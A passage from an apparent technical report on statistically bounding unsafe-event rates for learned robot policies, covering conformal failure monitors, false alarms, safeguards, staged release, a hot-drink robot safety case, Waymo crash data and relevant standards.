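3. It sorts these distances and takes the *k*th smallest as a threshold, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and ε is the permitted miss rate.
4. In use, the alarm sounds whenever the robot's state is closer to a stored state than the threshold.

A version that also compares the current state with safe ones gives fewer false alarms. In both versions, the alarm misses at most a share ε of unsafe runs on average, even if the distance measure separates safe states from unsafe ones poorly. Unsafe runs without a warning then make up at most ε × *p* of all runs. The guarantee holds only if the policy, the surroundings and the person's idea of safety stay the same.

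The smallest ε the method allows is 1/(*N* + 1), so 25 stopped runs can support a miss rate of 3.8%, and a miss rate of 1% needs 99. This is fewer than the 299 failures calculated above because the conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of runs the testers might have collected. In the common version of conformal prediction, which calibrates on separate data, a monitor calibrated on 99 failures for a miss rate of 1% has a 37% chance of exceeding that rate. Farid and colleagues raise this objection, since a company normally has only one set of data. To be 95% confident in its own monitor, the company still needs 299 failures.

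Feldman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that collided with obstacles in 52% of flights. With 25 stopped runs and an ε of 20%, the drone had no collisions in 50 test flights with the alarm. They then let the alarm trigger a backup controller that steered towards earlier safe flights. With an ε of 10%, the guarantee limits unwarned collisions to 5.2% of flights, but it doesn't cover what the robot does after an alarm, and the drone still collided in 14% of 50 flights.

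When the drone instead avoided the flagged region at all times, it collided in 32% of flights. These collisions happened at the corners of obstacles, outside the region. The stored states described the old policy's failures, and the changed policy failed in different places.

Small changes in the mix of failures also matter when ε is small. If the new mix differs from the recorded one by a total-variation distance of 0.01, the guaranteed limit for 99 stopped runs rises from 1% to about 3% under Feldman and colleagues' formula.

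Many detectors for VLAs use conformal prediction to limit false alarms rather than missed failures. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its threshold using only successful runs. Lowering a similar setting in *SAFECAST* (2026) reduces false alarms and raises the threshold for detecting failure. A buyer offered a monitor with a "95% conformal guarantee" should ask whether the other 5% refers to false alarms or missed failures.

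### False alarms and late alarms

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting on an alarm helps. They saved a simulator's state throughout each episode, then returned to those moments and tried different responses. One VLA failed 66 of 481 tasks. In only 14 of those failures did carrying on from any saved moment have at least a 50% chance of success, by a cautious estimate. Also allowing a scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, lets go if necessary and backs away, raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither response reached 50% from any saved moment, although some of those attempts might still have been rescued.

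They also calculated the highest tolerable false-alarm rate when each alarm stops the robot and restarts the task. An ideal detector that spotted every failure immediately could raise false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful episodes before the wasted restarts outweighed its benefit. A simple monitor with a target false-alarm rate of 5% was worse than no monitor. The tolerable rate is roughly proportional to the odds of failure, which were 66 failures to 415 successes for this policy. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it would be about 0.02% if the losses from failures and restarts were otherwise similar.

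A needless stop takes time and a restart but injures no one. If one unsafe event is as bad as 10,000 needless stops, and the policy would cause an unsafe event in one of every 1,000 episodes, a monitor that prevents 99% of those events is worth having even if it stops the robot needlessly in every episode. But people may not tolerate so many stops. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a robot that does 200 tasks a day would stop needlessly about ten times a day, or 50 times for each unsafe event the policy would cause. Its owner may well switch the monitor off, in which case it would prevent none of them.

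### When stopping is itself dangerous

All of this assumes that a stopped robot is harmless. An arm that stops while pressing on somebody's hand keeps the hand trapped. A humanoid that loses power to its legs falls over, and a drone needs to hover or land.

Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan to a counter when a child comes towards it. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot, leaving it holding the pan within the child's reach. They propose that the semantic check should instead increase the distance the action gate enforces, for example to 1 metre from the child rather than the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision. The robot then slows down, takes another route and puts the pan somewhere farther away. It stops or asks for help only if it can't keep that distance. Because a large model may take too long to assess the scene, the action gate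 also needs a cautious default until the result arrives.

Harm from needless stops adds to the combined rate. If *f* is the false-alarm rate and *g* is the chance that a needless stop hurts somebody, the total is approximately

*p* × *m* + *f* × *g*

If *f* is 5% and *g* is 1 in 1,000, the second term is 5 in 100,000, five times the 1 in 100,000 that gets past the safeguard in the earlier example. In that case, lowering the alarm threshold to catch more failures could make the robot more dangerous. Testers can estimate *g* by triggering stops at random moments during ordinary tasks, with dummies nearby, and recording what the robot drops, traps or falls on.

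### Should safety be inside the policy or outside it?

Kim and colleagues argue that safety trained into the policy can't be sufficient. Training data rarely contain catastrophic failures, and when the policy meets a hazard it has not learned to handle, nothing checks its decision before the motors carry it out. An outside safeguard can be designed so that the policy can't bypass it, and engineers can inspect, test and update it without retraining the policy. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) also argue for layered safeguards because people can deliberately trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions.

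One argument for training safety into the policy is that a filter based only on distances can't detect a dangerous way of handing over a knife, as Kim and colleagues accept. Such a filter may also treat the object the robot needs to pick up as an obstacle. A well-trained policy could keep the pan away from the child from the start, whereas a filter acts only when the two are already close. A filter's corrections can also push the policy into unfamiliar situations, as happened with AEGIS.

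Outside safeguards may also be less independent of the policy than they look. AEGIS relies on a vision-language model to choose the obstacle, and many semantic checks use large models too. Kim and colleagues say that an outside safeguard should share no weights or training objectives with the policy, and as little training data as possible. They concede that this is hard to ensure when different companies' models are trained on overlapping data, and call for ways to measure how often a model and its safeguard fail together.

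A compromise is to apply the barrier while the policy is generating its actions. The policy can then plan a whole movement around an obstacle, but the safeguard is less separate from the policy and so harder to check. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) takes this approach and reports 82.81% of episodes without a collision and 81.62% task success on the benchmark used for AEGIS.

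The argument for an outside limit is strong when harm depends on force, speed or distance, because engineers can test the limit without understanding the policy. Neither side has shown a low miss rate on a policy's own failures when harm depends on context. Developers can both train the policy with a limit on safety costs, as in SafeVLA, and add safeguards, but they can't assume that the two improvements multiply.

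Suppose a policy fails in 1 episode in 1,000, and 90% of its failures are easy to detect. A safeguard stops all the easy failures and misses 10% of the others, so it misses 1% of failures overall, and unstopped failures occur in 1 episode in 100,000. Retraining then eliminates all the easy failures. The policy now fails in only 1 episode in 10,000, but the safeguard misses 10% of the failures that remain, so the rate of unstopped failures is still 1 in 100,000. A company that multiplied the new failure rate by the old miss rate would claim 1 in 1 million.

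## Building the safety case and updating it in use

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It puts the bound, the safeguards and the assumptions in one place, where a reviewer can challenge each one. This section uses the example of a company with 1,000 household robots that each carry ten hot drinks a day from the kitchen to people in other rooms, or 3.65 million deliveries a year.

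### A case for a robot that carries hot drinks

| Part of the case | What the company writes down | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | With 95% confidence, version 4 of the policy, with its safeguards on, has an unsafe event in at most 1 in 100,000 deliveries | Statistical |
| Unsafe event | Hot liquid leaves the cup within 1 metre of a person | Judgement |
| Operating limits | One lidded cup of at most 250 ml, no stairs, no child under five in the home | Judgement |
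| Target rate | 1 in 100,000 deliveries, or about 37 events a year | Judgement |
| Real trials | 300,000 supervised deliveries without an unsafe event | Statistical |
| Simulation | 1 million deliveries to find faults, with no credit towards the bound | Judgement about which faults matter |
| Safeguards | A speed limit, and a stop that acts when the cup tilts too far | Statistical for the miss rate, judgement for the choice of staged failures |
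| Assumptions | The trial homes resemble customers' homes, and people behave the same without a supervisor | Judgement, partly checked with data |
| Withdrawal | Stop every robot after a burn that needs medical treatment; return to supervision when the record no longer supports the claim | Judgement for the first rule, statistical for the second |

The target is a number of spills near people, not burns. If 1 in 20 such spills burns somebody, 37 spills a year would cause about two burns. The company needs evidence for the 1 in 20 figure and has to defend about two burns a year as acceptable.

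The company doesn't count simulation results as evidence because it can't show that its simulator is accurate to within 1 in 100,000. It also doesn't need to multiply in the safeguards' miss rates separately, because the safeguards were on during the real trials and the bound already includes their effect. Testing the tilt stop by itself is still worthwhile, because in a day or two engineers can stage the 299 dangerous tilts needed to support a miss rate below 1%.

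An operating limit protects people only while something enforces it. An installer can check that no young child lives in the home, but grandchildren may still visit. If a small child is present in 1% of deliveries and the robot spills near the child in 1 of every 500 of those, visits alone add 2 unsafe events per 100,000 deliveries, twice the whole target. The company could have the robot refuse to carry hot drinks when it detects a child, but it would then need to know how often the robot fails to detect one.

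### Releasing the robot in stages

The company can't run 300,000 deliveries in a laboratory, so it runs most of them in homes while limiting how many people are at risk at once. Stage 1 takes place in test homes, with staff in protective clothing playing the residents. Stage 2 uses 100 volunteers' homes and stage 3 uses 1,000 customers' homes, both with supervisors who can stop the robot.

| Stage | Total clean deliveries by the end | Bound at the start | Unsafe events during the stage at that rate | Bound at the end |
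|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test homes | 3,000 | none | up to 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2. Volunteers | 30,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 27 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3. Supervised customers | 300,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 27 | 1 in 100,000 |
| First year without supervisors | 3.95 million | 1 in 100,000 | 37 | about 1 in 1.3 million |

The possible harm doesn't shrink from stage 2 to stage 3, because the company makes ten times as many deliveries at a tenth of the spill rate. Stopping at the first spill keeps the actual harm low. A policy that spills on 1 in 1,000 deliveries would probably do so within the first few days of stage 2. If the company then takes a day to halt all 100 robots, they make up to 1,000 more deliveries, with one more spill on average.

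Checking the bound at three points doesn't raise the 5% error rate as long as any unsafe event ends the sequence. A policy can pass a later check only if it also passed the earlier ones, so the later checks don't give a bad policy more chances to pass.

The bounds in the table assume that deliveries are independent. At ten deliveries a day per home, stages 2 and 3 each last 27 days and include 270 deliveries to every home. If the within-home correlation is only 0.01, the design effect is 3.7, and 300,000 deliveries provide about as much information as 81,000 independent ones. The bound is then about 3.7 in 100,000, and the company hasn't met its target. Spreading the same deliveries over 10,000 homes would lower the bound to about 1.3 in 100,000.

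### After an unsafe event or an update

Suppose the robot spills coffee beside someone on delivery 100,000, in the middle of stage 3. One event in 100,000 deliveries gives an upper bound of about 1 in 21,000. That is still better than the 1 in 10,000 the company needed to enter the stage, so supervised deliveries could reasonably resume once engineers understand the cause. But reaching the target now takes more deliveries, 474,000 in total under a plan that allowed one event from the beginning, or about 576,000 with the betting method described earlier. The company must have chosen one of these methods before the release began, because extending the test after the spill would weaken its confidence in the bound.

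ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise in cars even when nothing has broken, contains a similar rule. Betschinske and colleagues describe its stopping criterion, which uses the zero-failure formula to set the required test distance. If hazardous behaviour occurs, engineers may have to change the system and begin a new test, depending on how severe the result could have been. They are not allowed to extend the old test.

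Retraining the policy to prevent the spill creates a new version, whose count starts at zero unless the company can bound how much the policy's behaviour has changed. With 1,000 robots, stages 2 and 3 take 54 days, so a company that retrains every month and restarts the count each time would never leave the supervised stages. Fitting a better lid is easier to defend because it doesn't change the policy's weights, but engineers still have to judge whether the new lid changes how the robot grips the cup.

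Once the supervisors leave, the robot needs another way to detect spills, such as weighing the cup before and after each trip. The company also needs a rule for returning to supervision. At exactly the target rate, the fleet would average three events a month, and seven or more in a month would be strong evidence that the rate is higher. But a policy with twice the target rate has a 61% chance of staying below seven in a given month. The safety case has a stricter rule, which ends unsupervised use as soon as the record stops supporting the claim, even if the record doesn't prove the claim false. A policy with a tenth of the target rate would usually stay in unsupervised use under this rule. Its first event would come after about 100 days on average, and one event in 1.3 million deliveries still supports a bound below 0.4 in 100,000.

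### Counting the supervisor's interventions

When a supervisor steadies a tilting cup, no spill is logged, but the intervention counts against the policy because the robot would have spilled without it. For example, if supervisors step in this way 12 times during the first 30,000 deliveries and nobody sees a spill, the policy's failure count is 12.

| What the company counts | Events | 95% upper bound |
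|---|---|---|
| Spills only | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Interventions that reviewers think prevented a spill | 3 | 2.6 in 10,000 |
| All interventions | 12 | 6.5 in 10,000 |

Counting all 12 is the cautious choice, but it penalizes supervisors who step in early. The middle row is fairer if the reviewers are good, but they have to guess what would have happened if the supervisor had not stepped in, and the company paying them wants a low number. Writing the rule beforehand and replaying the recorded motion with a dummy both help. The company can never use the first row to justify removing the supervisors.

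The road-safety study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) treated a self-driving car as still in control if it crashed after a human supervisor took over for a last-moment avoidance manoeuvre. Otherwise an operator could improve its record by having supervisors take over just before impact. The rule covers only crashes, but a bound on the rate of unsafe behaviour in unsupervised driving would also have to include takeovers that prevented a crash.

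### When near misses can stand in for harm

If the cup tilts more than 20° near somebody in 1 of every 100 deliveries, stage 1 alone will contain about 30 such near misses. That is enough to show which rooms and movements cause them, months before the company could expect to see many spills.

Estimating a spill rate from a near-miss rate requires data on how often near misses end in spills. Suppose an earlier version of the policy had 500 near misses and 5 of them, or 1 in 100, ended in a spill. Retraining then cuts near misses to 1 in 500 deliveries. If the old ratio still holds, the new spill rate is 1 in 50,000 deliveries. Because this ratio rests on only five spills, its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.3% to 2.3%, which gives a new spill rate between 1 in 150,000 and 1 in 21,000.

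The ratio between near misses and spills may also have changed. Retraining could have removed the gentle tilts that never spilled anything and left the violent ones, in which case near misses would fall by 80% and the spill rate would stay the same. The company can check this only by measuring the ratio on the new version, using real spills or staged ones with water and dummies. It also has to identify harms that give no warning, such as when a motor fails suddenly and the robot drops a cup that never tilted.

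A rise in near misses is a good reason to pause a release, even if nobody has measured the ratio of near misses to accidents, because a needless pause does little harm. A drop in near misses should not speed up a release until that ratio has stayed stable across several policy versions and kinds of home.

### What millions of driverless miles permit

Waymo's robotaxis have far more exposure than any household robot, so their record shows what data from a large fleet can establish. A July 2026 preprint by Teoh and colleagues, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to the end of 2024 with about 222 billion miles driven by all drivers in the same urban areas and years. Both figures exclude motorways.

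The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report trivial bumps that people seldom report. The researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes.

| Crashes | Waymo count | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
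|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | none given |

The intervals for all crashes and for injuries are narrow enough to show that Waymo's rates were lower than the human average. For cyclists, three crashes are consistent with any rate from 62% below that of human drivers to more than three times as high. For deaths, human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, so a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have had a 33% chance of having none. The zero-failure bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate is 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

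Waymo's newer figures cover 271.3 million miles driven by June 2026 and show 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than its human benchmark. The percentages imply about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. A simple Poisson calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction. The company says it still hasn't driven enough to test deaths separately.

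One or two fatal crashes could change the result of that test. With no fatal crash in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be half the human rate that Teoh and colleagues found. One fatal crash raises it to about 80% of that rate, and two put it slightly above. The record includes a fatal crash from September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and an oncoming car struck and killed the rider, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Nothing in that account suggests that the Waymo car was at fault, but these crash rates count every crash involving a vehicle, regardless of fault.

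The same figures show the risk of estimating serious harm from minor harm. In Waymo's human benchmark, about 1 injury crash in 18 was serious, compared with about 1 in 60 among its own cars. Part of the gap arises because Waymo reports minor injuries more completely than people do, and three serious crashes are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. Still, applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes instead of three.

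Both comparisons use average human driving, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating this average doesn't make a vehicle safe. They also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Waymo's figures pool all its software versions, so they describe the fleet's history better than they describe the current release. A new version that caused serious crashes at the human rate would have a 12% chance of causing none in its first 10 million miles. Waymo responds that it uses a safety case, prepared before each release, to decide whether a version is safe enough, and later uses the road record to check that process.

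These rates can be calculated only because Waymo publishes its mileage. Teoh and colleagues had to leave other companies out of the comparison because they publish little or no mileage and no national rule requires it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage because it compares the mix of crash types among crashes that happened, but a type can become a smaller share of crashes while its rate rises. Before a company can claim that its robots spill hot drinks on people less often than humans do, somebody must also measure how often people spill drinks on one another, per cup carried.

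### What developers and standards bodies provide

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. It includes a VLA that moves the robot and a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans the task and calls the VLA as a tool. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

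In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the model beats its predecessor on two other benchmarks, which test whether it keeps to physical constraints and notices people nearby. They also say that it halted a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. In one of their tests, which is directly relevant to drinks, the model had to find the moment in a video when something important happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was right 91.3% of the time, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average, which would be nearly 30 ml of coffee if it pours at 30 ml a second.

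As the announcements describe them, these evaluations score a reasoning model's decisions on test cases that DeepMind chose, and none estimates the rate of unsafe behaviour in deployment. That rate would also depend on how often each situation arises in homes and on what the VLA does with the cup. The scores could still help the company choose between models or find faults to stage in its own trials.

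Google DeepMind doesn't offer the models as safety components either. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on them where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which seems to rule out carrying hot drinks near people. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which predates this release, says the feature that stops work when people approach "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The drinks company therefore needs its own tilt stop with a measured miss rate.

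Hardware makers offer some safeguards for the outer layers. A Mint article describes an Nvidia system that interprets sensor data and stops a humanoid when conditions aren't safe, and a robot from the German company Neura that collapses onto itself if it can't recover its balance. The article gives no failure rate for either.

Standards cover parts of the problem:

- ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025, has one part for industrial robots and one for the workplaces that use them. The new edition takes in earlier guidance on robots that share a space with workers. It doesn't cover homes, where ISO 13482 on personal care robots, first published in 2014, is closer.
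- UL 4600, first published in 2020, is the most relevant to the form of the argument. It requires a safety case and lists what the case should address, but it sets no pass mark for the rate of harm. Its authors wrote it mainly for vehicles that drive themselves.
- The ISO standard on humanoids that can lose their balance is still due by mid-2028. A rule about falling would not cover a robot that stays upright and pours coffee on someone.

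On 2 October, Koetsier (2026) wrote in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that standards for humanoids without fences were nowhere near ready, although several makers already had large orders. Until those standards are ready, a company that complies with every applicable standard may still have to choose and defend its own target rate of unsafe behaviour for a learned policy.

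### Questions for a reviewer of a claimed bound

1. What counts as an unsafe event, and did the testers write the definition before the first trial?
2. How many events a year would the bound allow across the whole fleet, and how severe could they be?
3. How many different homes and people do the trials cover, and how did the calculation allow for repeated trials in the same home?
4. Which version of the weights and hardware ran in those trials, and is it the one on sale?
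5. How often did supervisors intervene, and how many of those interventions are in the count?
6. Did the testers fix the number of trials and the stopping rule in advance, and how many other versions did they test?
7. If the bound relies on simulation, near misses or a safeguard's miss rate, which real failures support that step?
8. Which conditions had no trials, and what keeps the robot out of them?
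9. What result would make the company withdraw the robot, and how would it find out?
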